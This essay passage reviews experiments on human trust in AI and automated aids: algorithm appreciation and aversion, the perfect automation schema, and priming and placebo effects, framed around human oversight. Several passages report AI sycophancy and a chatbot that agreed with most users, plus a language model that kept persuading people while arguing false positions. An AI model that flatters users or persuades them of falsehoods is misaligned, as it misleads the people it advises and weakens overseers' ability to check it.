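Other experiments also find that people judge a text more harshly when it has an AI label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a nationally representative British sample, the label made information seem less accurate but did not significantly affect support for the policy described. People may well accept that a machine is neutral and still prefer a human. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), participants thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones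 but trusted the human ones more.

The quality of the writing doesn't seem to explain this. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the real author and the stated author separately. Participants trusted text by a language model more than text by people, but they also trusted text more when it was labelled as human. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), online comments labelled as human received an average trust rating of 3.69, against 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. The last two did not differ significantly, so the human label may have raised trust, rather than the AI label lowering it.

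### Advice with "algorithm" on the label

Labelling advice as a machine's makes it more persuasive when people have to estimate a number they don't know. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other participants. They found similar gaps when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed how attractive someone would find a potential date. They called this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers tried to predict the dating result, they expected the opposite on average, that people would favour the human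 advice.

The word "algorithm" was enough to change behaviour, which looks like the machine heuristic, though a belief in objectivity is only one possible reason. People who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight (r = .21), so some of them may have understood what a calculation is good for. They were also right to listen, because the person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. If anything, people listened too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, and Logg and colleagues reckoned that participants should have adopted it outright, but the average weight of advice was 0.34.

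People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment, which is the choice an overseer usually faces. Before estimating how a US state ranked for air passengers, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Professional experience weakened the preference further. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 lay people on the same estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and those who received the algorithm's advice made less accurate forecasts than lay people who received it. Trained overseers may be more like these professionals than like the usual online volunteers.

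Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether people rely more on algorithmic advice when a task is harder. Participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, then saw advice from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, labelling the advice as algorithmic raised the weight participants gave it by about 0.11 on easy pictures and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. If overseers behave the same way, they will rely more on the machine when its output is harder for them to check.

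In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by about 0.145 when it came from the algorithm. The algorithm label therefore made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad. However, the estimates also imply that the label raised the weight people gave to good and bad advice alike, so part of its effect was to make them more accepting of advice in general. Advice that is double the true number is also fairly easy to catch, and many of the errors an overseer has to find are subtler.

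### Rational advisers and unchanged donations

A more recent experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), measured both perceived rationality and behaviour. Participants were entered in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, a second did so with another participant, and a third received no advice.

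Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational and trustworthy than the human ones. On seven-point scales, the AI averaged 5.82 for rationality against 4.45 for humans, a difference of 0.98 standard deviations, and 5.64 against 4.35 for trustworthiness. Yet participants pledged an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences between these pledges were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect, because the results were about 2.4 times as likely if it made no difference as under the alternative Maier and colleagues tested. The data are also compatible with a drop of around £10.

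The ratings may reflect the conversations as much as any belief about machines. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per chat, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts and reasons, which gave participants grounds for calling it rational. The rationality questions also asked what participants had expected of the adviser, but participants answered them after the chat, so expectation and experience are hard to separate.

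Participants had little reason to change their minds, because the AI affirmed what they were doing in 87% of the chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. When advisers named a sum, the average was almost the same for the AI (£36.7) and humans (£35.9). Most people had also largely decided already. In the two groups with advisers, the amount participants had in mind beforehand explained about 69% of the variation in final donations that adviser type did not.

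Even so, seeing an AI as rational seems only weakly linked to following its advice. Among people who talked to the AI, perceived rationality correlated at .80 with trustworthiness and .52 with how convincing the advice was, but only .16 with how much they said it had changed their minds, which was not significant. Calling the AI rational seems to have been largely a way of praising it. Rationality may also have been of little relevance to the question, since logic alone can't settle how much of a prize someone owes to strangers. The machine label did change behaviour in Logg and colleagues' study, where participants had a factual question and advice that differed from their first guess.

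Lowering people's opinion of an AI doesn't necessarily reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a sycophantic AI (one that tells users what they want to hear) with 2,610 people. The two more specific warnings each lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and reduced trust, but had a limited effect on how susceptible people were to its advice.

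### When people prefer AI

Algorithm appreciation is not the norm. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans by a wider margin (d = −0.50). A second meta-analysis, of consumers' responses (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), finds a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that depends heavily on the setting and on how researchers study it.

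MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or working out the period of a painting. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it does at least as well as people, because they want to be treated as individuals. A recruiter may likewise regard screening CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants see it as very personal. Overseers are usually in the recruiter's position, so studies of patients and applicants may overstate overseers' reluctance to accept AI.

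The meta-analysis also allows a test of the hyper-rational image, since people who saw AI as a purely logical reasoner should prefer it for tasks that require logic. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, 13 coders rated 93 kinds of decision by how much logical reasoning they involve, and the ratings did not significantly predict a preference for AI. For decisions that called for a lot of logic and little personal treatment, people mildly preferred humans (d = −0.20). Their preferences depended on whether AI seemed better than people at the particular job, which is a more sensible basis than a stereotype about logic. But the coders, not the participants, judged how capable the AI would seem, and the newest studies date from 2022, so most participants had never used a modern chatbot.

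Even where both conditions held, results varied a lot. With eight outliers removed, the 80% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.14, a slight preference for humans, to 0.67. The preference for AI was also stronger in studies of attitudes than of behaviour, which fits what Maier and colleagues found.

### When the shortcut is right

Trusting a machine because it is a machine can be reasonable. Bogert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human judgment. Someone who knows only that one forecast came from a person and another from an algorithm would do well to favour the algorithm's. Sundar also describes heuristics as generalisations that people often refine with experience.

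The shortcut treats objectivity and accuracy as the same thing, though, and a system can have one without the other. A scoring program may treat identical files the same way at any hour, while a tired court officer may not. But if developers trained the program on unfair past decisions, it will repeat the unfairness just as consistently.

Chatbots don't even have the consistency of a pocket calculator, which gives the same answer whoever is asking. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested an average of less than £40 when it named a sum, and it usually endorsed what the person was already planning. Participants rated it highly for rationality even though its answer depended on who it was talking to.

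How strongly an overseer holds the belief also matters. Suppose a system reads 100 scans, 20 of them blurred. It gets 80 right overall, but only 8 of the blurred ones, or 40%. A radiologist who would be right on 60% of the blurred scans should override the system on those.

Now suppose the radiologist knows how blurring affects the system but believes it is right 98% of the time overall. Among 100 scans, the radiologist would expect blurring in about 9.8 of the 98 right readings and 1.2 of the 2 wrong ones. The system would then be right on 89% of blurred scans, so the radiologist accepts its reading. The radiologist has seen the warning sign and understood it, but still passes the error because they overestimate the system's accuracy. If the system really were right 98% of the time, accepting its reading would be the better decision.

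## What one error does to someone who expects perfection

A radiologist who believes that a system reads 98% of scans correctly will eventually see it get an easy one wrong. How much that error matters depends on the kind of belief it contradicts. Some psychologists think that many people hold the perfect automation schema, which combines high expectations of machines with the belief that a machine is either perfect or useless. Such people would probably rely on the machine too much at first, because they see no reason to check it. Once they noticed an error, their trust would collapse and they would start rejecting good outputs along with bad ones. The astronauts in *2001* respond to HAL's false alarm about the antenna in much this way. A film that taught people to expect a flawless machine could therefore cause over-reliance until they noticed an error, and under-reliance afterward.

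### Two ways to expect 95%

Suppose that two overseers, Carla and David, start work with a new system, and that both expect 95% of its outputs to be right. Carla's belief is graded. It is as strong as if she had already seen 19 right outputs and 1 wrong one, and she adds each new output to the tally:

expected accuracy = (19 + right outputs seen) / (20 + all outputs seen)

David thinks in all-or-none terms, giving a 90% chance that the system is perfect and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. He also expects it to be right 95% of the time, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. He updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the possibility that better fits what he has seen. Both overseers see nine right outputs, then a wrong one, then ten more right ones.

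| Expected accuracy | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 95% |
| After 9 right outputs | 96.6% | 99.99% |
| After 1 wrong output | 93.3% | 50% |
| After 10 more right outputs | 95% | 50% |

A perfect system would certainly get the first nine right, while a broken one would do so only once in 512 tries, so David becomes almost sure the system is perfect. But a perfect system can't make an error, so after a single one he has to conclude that the system is broken. The same error lowers Carla's expectation by about three percentage points.

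David's arithmetic is correct, but his trust can't recover because he never considered that the system might be good and still make mistakes. A real person would probably stop believing the system was broken after enough right answers, so the example exaggerates how long the loss of trust would last.

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and David is right 75% of the time when he works alone. Until he notices an error, he accepts every answer, including the wrong ones. After that he ignores the system and gets 75 cases in 100 right, when accepting every answer would have gotten him 90.

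All-or-none thinking makes sense for some machines. A pocket calculator that gets one sum wrong is broken, and its owner should throw it away. But an AI system that has learned from data will get some cases wrong even when it is working as intended.

How trust changes differs from person to person. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people who worked with an automated threat detector into three groups: those whose trust followed a roughly Bayesian pattern, "oscillators", and "disbelievers". The disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly. But they tended to have low expectations of its performance, whereas the schema predicts that trust will collapse among people with high expectations.

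### Soldiers in camouflage

The idea of the schema came out of research connected with the US Army. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and said whether it showed a soldier. About half the photographs contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. A computer program called a "contrast detector" helped the students by marking each photograph "present" or "absent".

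In one experiment, the researchers told half the students that they would see a program's answers and the other half that they would see the previous participant's, and warned both groups that this help would not be perfect. The students expected the program to make about 14 errors in 200 answers and the previous participant about 46. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people who have not yet worked with an aid can judge it only by stereotypes, which may come from films and advertisements.

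These students had high expectations, but they did not expect perfection. They expected 14 errors, so they had no reason to be shocked by the first. They were also comparing the program with another student who had no special training.

Students relied too much on the program in some experiments and too little in others. When they saw the program's answer before giving their own, they were wrong on 27% of the photographs that the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right. This pattern held whether the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the program's answer, then chose whether their own answers or the program's would decide how many cafeteria coupons they won. Even among students who had learned that the program did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers.

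This looks like the two-stage pattern, but the two groups saw the program's answer at different points, and nobody tracked one person's reliance before and after an error. Some students also had reasons unrelated to the program's mistakes. About 44% of those with a human helper and 17% of those with the program said they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves.

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) compared the two kinds of help in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but were more likely to under-use the automated ones. The researchers explained the discrepancy by assuming that people have a perfect automation schema. Like the machine heuristic, the schema began as an explanation after the fact, and other researchers had to test whether anyone actually thought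 this way.

An older experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues recount does not fit the theory well. John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, with each part of the plant under manual or automatic control. One part failed periodically. Participants who had chosen automatic control rarely switched to manual control within a session, even after a failure. But the faulty part failed under manual control too, so switching would have gained them little.

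### Measuring the schema

Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire with separate parts for high expectations and all-or-none thinking. In two studies, people filled it in, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after the aids made errors, but high expectations were not significantly associated with the loss. This matches the example of Carla and David, who had the same expectation but reacted very differently to an error.

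The two parts of the questionnaire were weakly correlated, so people who expect a lot of machines are not especially likely to think in all-or-none terms. If the two traits were unrelated and a third of people scored high on each, one person in nine would score high on both. Huber and colleagues suggest treating the traits as separate ideas, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema.

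In three later studies, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking did not predict trust. Two of the studies used a simulator of human-robot interaction, and the third surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which is designed to stop the aircraft from flying into the ground. Despite the apparent contradiction, these results are compatible with those of Huber and colleagues. The later studies related the schema to how much people trusted a machine, while Huber and colleagues looked at how much trust people lost after an error. High expectations may matter mostly for the former and all-or-none thinking for the latter.

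The questionnaire's items have poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions about the same trait do not agree well. Such noise usually hides real relationships, so the pilots' all-or-none thinking might have mattered more than the scores suggested. In 2022, Gibson, Capiola and colleagues published an updated scale that was more consistent, but it predicted how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they would endorse its use only about as well as the old one. The noise was therefore probably not hiding much, at least for these three outcomes, which are all self-reported rather than measured from behavior.

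### Which errors do the most damage

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that an automated aid's failures lowered people's trust more than its successes raised it, especially when the participant's final answer was wrong. In each of 40 image-recognition trials, participants answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again and then rated their trust.

Carla would show this imbalance too, so it is not evidence of all-or-none thinking. At the start, one right output would raise her expectation from 95% to 95.2%, but one wrong output would lower it to 90.5%, a change 19 times as large. Anyone who expects a system to be right nearly all the time learns much more from a wrong answer than from a right one.

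A failure can also make someone a better overseer by leading them to check more carefully. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated process with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more strongly than its correct recommendations did. A failure does harm when it leads the overseer to stop considering the system's output at all.

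Errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. In two experiments on detecting targets, an automated aid made its errors either on easy trials or on hard ones, and the easy errors undermined people's trust in it. People have some reason to react this way. Suppose, in another invented example, that an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is working properly and a 10% chance that it is broken. A working system gets 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones wrong, and a broken system gets half of all cases wrong. The chance that the system is broken rises to about 23% after an error on a hard case, and to about 85% after an error on an easy one.

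The second conclusion is sound only if the cases that are easy for people are also easy for the machine. An AI system may misread a scan that any student could read and still outperform specialists on difficult scans, so an error on an easy case is weak evidence about the rest of its work. Overseers are also more likely to notice errors on easy cases, because they know the answers. They may lose faith in a good system that makes a few obvious mistakes while continuing to trust a worse one whose mistakes are hard to see.

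Whether the error is a false alarm or a miss also matters. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, describe a 2006 experiment by Sanchez with warning systems. People whose system gave only false alarms almost never acted on its alarms, but almost always trusted it when it stayed silent. People whose system only missed problems did the reverse. Both groups learned which kind of mistake their system made and discounted only the affected outputs, rather than treating the whole system as useless. However, they had many trials to learn this, and older adults took longer to adjust than younger ones.

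### Algorithm aversion

The best-known claim about errors comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes it as a tendency to lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in people after seeing both make the same mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

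Logg and colleagues' later finding of algorithm appreciation need not conflict with this. Their participants received an algorithm's advice without first seeing it fail, so under the schema they were still in the first stage.

Losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person can be reasonable. With Carla's way of updating, one error lowers any expectation based on 20 earlier cases by 1/21 of its value. The students who looked for soldiers would then lower their expectation for the program from 93% to about 89%, and for the person from 77% to about 73%. The program loses slightly more but is still well ahead, so it would be irrational to choose the person afterwards.

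Alarcon (2021), *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force, supports the idea that people hold some errors against machines more than against people. It compared robot and human partners who let participants down by performing badly, ignoring their interests or acting without integrity. Perceived trustworthiness fell more for robots than for humans, but only after some kinds of violation, and poor performance did much more damage than the other two. Scores on the perfect automation schema predicted part of the change in how benevolent a partner seemed. This is rather indirect support for the schema, because a belief about how well machines work would more naturally affect how competent a partner seemed.

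### The imperfect automation schema

Experiments by psychologists in Berlin contradict both stages of the theory. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, asked 823 people to make decisions with the help of a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system. The three experiments involved loans, malignant cells in simulated X-ray images, and containers in a simulated chemical plant. In each, half the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation, and the other half received only right ones. All participants then rated their adviser.

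| Average trust rating | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-ray images | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human most in all three tasks. They also underestimated how reliable their advisers were. In the X-ray task, they put reliability at 77% on average, although 90% or 100% of the recommendations they had received were right. They did not forgive the human's error more readily than the machines' errors. Rieger and colleagues called this pattern an imperfect automation schema.

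The result on forgiveness is less secure than the result on trust. With about 46 people in each group, an experiment of this kind would reliably detect a difference in forgiveness only if it was very large, around 0.8 standard deviations. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) is more convincing because it followed the same people through three periods of a simulated X-ray task, which makes a difference in forgiveness easier to detect. Support was perfect in the first period, failed at times in the second and was perfect again in the third. Trust and reliance rose, fell after the failures and recovered afterwards, and people forgave the AI as readily as they forgave a human. The strict all-or-none view also can't explain the recovery.

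Participants in this study also trusted a human expert more than the AI, and the AI more than a novice. This could explain why the Berlin results differ from the American ones, because Dzindolet and colleagues' students had compared a program with another student, and an AI may seem better than a random student but worse than a specialist. Twenty years of everyday experience with software that fails could also have lowered people's expectations. In a hospital or a bank, the alternative to the AI is usually a trained colleague, so the Berlin comparison is closer to most oversight work.

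The loan experiment shows that one error may have little effect on average. Participants who saw only correct recommendations put their adviser's reliability at 86.4%, and those who saw an error put it at 82.7%. That 3.7-point difference is close to Carla's. She would expect 96.7% accuracy after ten correct outputs and 93.3% after nine correct and one wrong. David's expectations in the same two cases would differ by 50 points.

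However, a small average drop could come from a few people reacting strongly. If 7% of participants had reacted like David and everyone else had ignored the error, the average would have fallen by about the same amount. An organisation with fifty overseers might therefore see little overall change after a well-publicised failure, even if three or four of them stopped using the system. The error also had a larger effect on perceived reliability in the other two experiments.

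Lower trust in machines did not always change what people did. In the loan experiment, participants' decisions were about equally close to the recommendations whether the adviser was a human, an AI or a decision support system. Participants who had seen an error departed further from the advice, whoever gave it. Under-use of good machines is still a problem. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

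The preference for humans also reversed when participants imagined being judged. Asked who should assess their own loan application, they were more willing to leave it entirely to an AI (3.68 on average) or a decision support system (3.93) than to a human (2.79). Rieger and colleagues suggest that people who are being assessed want fairness and little personal bias. People may thus accept one part of the hyper-rational image, that machines are impartial, without believing that they are nearly infallible. If so, a film that convinced viewers only that a machine is neutral would not set them up to lose trust sharply when it makes an error.

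### Errors by language models

Recent work with chatbots gives little sign of a collapse in trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that a language model had argued for a false position four times in a row. The model still persuaded them 61% of the time in the next round when they were unsure of their own answer. It persuaded participants who were already very confident 21% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

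This fits a part of Dzindolet and colleagues' framework that does not depend on the schema. They proposed that people compare a machine's reliability with their own and rely on the machine if it seems better. On this view, even someone who has lost much of their trust in a machine will keep relying on it if they think they would do worse alone. A novice who sees an AI fail may therefore keep following it despite no longer trusting it, while an expert can go back to their own judgment.

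## Descriptions given just before use

Beliefs built up over many years are hard to trace to a source, so some researchers supply the belief themselves. They give everyone the same system, describe it differently to different groups and compare the groups' responses. A one-paragraph description is a weak substitute for decades of films, but researchers can assign it at random, whereas people in the film surveys had chosen their own films.

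### One chatbot, three motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) varied what 310 participants believed about the motives of a mental health support chatbot. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it was malicious and would try to deceive them, and the rest that it had no motives. Participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn says the idea came from the placebo effect in medicine and from science fiction about AI companions.

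About half of each group talked to GPT-3, a language model that writes new text in reply to the user. The other half talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. GPT-3 users gave it these average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating of GPT-3 | Caring introduction | No motives | Manipulative introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
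| Effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

The introductions significantly changed all four ratings, although the chatbot was identical. People who expected it to care rated it higher on all four. Those who expected manipulation trusted it less than people who expected no motives did, but rated its advice about as effective.

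With ELIZA, the introductions made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Average trustworthiness was about 2, and effectiveness was close to 1, the bottom of the scale. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that descriptions matter more when the AI is more sophisticated. The ratings were so low that a bad introduction could hardly have lowered them further, but a good one could have raised them and didn't. ELIZA's users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, and a favorable introduction apparently didn't keep them from noticing. This suggests that descriptions influence overseers most when errors are hard to see.

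Many people didn't believe what the researchers told them about the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative.

Even 44% looks too high. The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* gives average ratings from the people who called the chatbot manipulative, and these averages imply how many such people there were. For example, an average of 2.94 is 47 divided by 16. All the averages fit a group of 16 for GPT-3 and 17 for ELIZA, or 33 people in total. By the same method, 99 people had received the manipulative introduction, so at most a third of them believed it. Only 15 of ELIZA's 150 users thought it was caring, so the 88% figure can apply only to GPT-3.

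Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the negative introduction may have prompted people to form their own opinion instead of giving them one. Liu also told The Tech (2023), MIT's student newspaper, that when asked at the end about the chatbot's motive, many of these people did not name manipulation. A simpler explanation is that they had just spent half an hour with a chatbot that was not trying to manipulate them, so they reasonably stopped believing the warning.

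### When the belief changes the replies

A user's belief can also change what the chatbot writes. GPT-3 bases its replies on the conversation so far, so a suspicious user who writes curtly may receive colder answers, which seem to confirm the suspicion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this a feedback loop. They looked for it with two programs that score the emotional tone of each message.

Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides of the conversation grew more negative as it went on. The evidence for a positive trend among people who thought it cared is weaker, because one of the two programs detected a slight one in GPT-3's messages but neither detected one in the users' messages. With ELIZA, whose rules don't adapt to a user's mood, tone did not change significantly in either group.

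The downward spiral was also small and rests on the same 16 people. By one program's scores, their messages became more negative by about 0.002 per message, or about 0.1 over a 50-message conversation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also grouped people by the motive they later attributed to the chatbot, not by the introduction they had received. A bad conversation could therefore have convinced someone that the chatbot was manipulative, rather than the reverse. The same doubt applies to the ratings grouped this way, which differ far more than those in the table. People who thought GPT-3 cared rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, and people who thought it manipulative rated it at 2.38.

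If the loop is real, it matters for overseers who check a system by talking to it. In ASU News, Ed Finn, another of the researchers, warns that people who approach AI suspiciously will end up in antagonistic relationships with it. But suspicion is part of an overseer's job. A suspicious tester might get worse replies from a chatbot than ordinary users do, and a friendly tester might miss how it responds to hostile users. A radiologist who checks a program's finished scan readings doesn't have this problem, because the radiologist's attitude doesn't change the readings.

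### Help from an AI that does not exist

In another group of experiments, participants believe an AI is helping them when none is. Researchers call any resulting benefit the placebo effect of AI, after the sugar pills that make some patients feel better.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words online, with 45 seconds for each. They told some participants that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. Others heard that a program would respond to their mistakes, and a third group expected no help. In fact, everyone received the same puzzles in random order. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255, having excluded the others mostly for failing questions about the instructions.

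People who thought the program responded to their mistakes expected to do better than those without help, and afterwards still thought they had. The story about a webcam AI had no significant effect on either judgement. Participants solved 71.1% of the puzzles with the supposed error-based help, 67.6% with the supposed webcam AI and 70.6% with neither, and these differences were not significant.

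Expectations varied a lot from person to person, so Kosch and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each participant worked both with and without the webcam AI. The 75 people whose data were usable expected to solve an average of 24.4 out of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it. These results were 7.7 times as likely if the sham AI made no difference to performance as under the alternative that the researchers tested. Afterwards, participants still rated their performance with the AI as better.

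On average, people's forecasts for the AI round were almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone, so these numbers don't show that the description made them overconfident. An overseer who credits the machine with their own good work may come to defer to it too often.

Kosch and colleagues did find one link with performance. The more someone expected to gain from the AI, the more their score with it exceeded their score without it (r = .28, or about 8% of the variation). They see this as a sign that belief may help some people. However, participants made each forecast just before the round it covered. Those who had the AI in the second round may have expected to improve with practice and then done so, which could produce the same correlation even if belief had no effect.

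### A twentieth of a second to see a letter

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to make people do worse by giving them low expectations, the opposite of a placebo effect. In their task, a letter flashed on a screen for 50 milliseconds before a scribble replaced it. Participants pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. For half of each person's 400 choices, a message said that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, supposedly measured through electrodes on two fingers. The pace was random throughout.

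The researchers tested 66 people and analysed data from 64. About half of them read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, lowered their stress and was very reliable. The others read that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was "very unreliable and risky".

Both groups estimated that they would score higher with the AI than without it. Averaged across estimates made before and after the task, the figures were about 142 correct out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description made no clear difference. Kloft and colleagues call this tendency to expect better results with AI, even after a warning, the AI performance bias.

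Participants also performed slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%, a gain of one or two correct answers in 200, and took 604 milliseconds to answer instead of 611. Practice had a larger effect on speed: people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. They got about 180 of the 200 choices right, so they had badly underestimated themselves both with the AI and without it.

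To find out how the choices had changed, Kloft and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions. It treats a choice as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally wobbles but on average drifts towards the right answer, and the person responds when it reaches one of two boundaries, which stand for the two possible answers. The drift rate v is the speed at which useful evidence builds up. The distance a between the boundaries is the amount of evidence the person requires. A third quantity, non-decision time, covers seeing the letter and pressing the key. In the simplest version, with the noise set to 1 and no initial lean towards either answer:

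share of right answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × v))

Demanding more evidence raises the boundary separation, a, and makes people more accurate but slower, while gathering evidence faster raises the drift rate, v, and makes them both more accurate and quicker. The participants were slightly quicker and slightly more accurate, so greater caution alone can't explain the change. With the sham AI, the fitted drift rate was about 6% higher, the boundaries were about 2% further apart and the non-decision time was about 4% shorter.

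A higher drift rate resembles higher sensitivity, but these people became only slightly better at recognising letters, and this may not carry over to recognising an AI's mistakes. It is also unclear whether belief in the AI caused the improvement. When the researchers revealed the trick, 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 had partly believed in it and 10 had not, yet the effect did not depend on these answers. The screen had told participants that the AI would monitor their behaviour, and people may concentrate harder when they feel watched. However, neither their reported workload nor the sweat on their skin, a sign of arousal, differed significantly when the AI was supposedly on.

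### Why the warning had so little effect

A short introduction changed how people saw a chatbot's motives, but a longer and harsher one barely changed what they expected of an AI in the letter task. The contrast depends partly on which introductions one compares. Flattering stories worked with GPT-3 and in the word puzzles, while most people who were told that the chatbot was manipulative didn't believe it. The main thing to explain is therefore why negative descriptions have such weak effects.

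Kloft and colleagues think that people arrive with such a favourable view of AI that a short text can't undo it. Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an AI will help, and then reads a warning that is twice as likely to appear if the AI is harmful. They should still be 82% sure that it will help, a drop of 8 percentage points. Someone else has no idea whether a chatbot cares, and gives it a 50% chance. An equally informative statement that it does should raise that to 67%, a rise of 17 points.

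The participants' explanations partly support this. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues showed the negative description to 90 people and asked why they expected to do better or worse. Nearly half gave reasons that favoured the AI, such as its general power or helpfulness. One wrote of AI models, "I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Almost a third were uncertain, and only four expected the AI to hinder their performance.

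The follow-up also shows that the favourable view weakens when people have to understand the warning. Half of these people had to answer every question about the description correctly before they could continue, and they expected less benefit from the AI than the rest did on every measure. They expected about 3 more right answers out of 200 with the AI, which the researchers could not distinguish from no gain, while the rest expected about 20 more. They still expected to be somewhat faster and better overall. Part of the performance bias may therefore come from people who skim the instructions, as overseers presumably also do with a supplier's warnings.

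The warning was also muddled. Before reading that the AI made people perform worse, the negative group read that people perform more efficiently when a task's difficulty suits their stress level, and that the researchers had developed the AI for that reason. They also read that the algorithm was constantly learning. A reader could reasonably conclude that the idea was sensible but had run into early problems, and that their version might work.

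An introduction probably also influences beliefs about a chatbot's motives more than beliefs about its competence. Few people have a settled view of a particular chatbot's motives, which are hard to observe, so they rely heavily on the introduction, whereas most people already have some opinion about whether computers are useful. The ratings of GPT-3 only partly fit this explanation. The manipulative introduction lowered trust in the chatbot but not the rating of its advice, while the caring introduction raised both. People may think that a chatbot that cares will also try harder, or they may just be in a better mood when they rate it.

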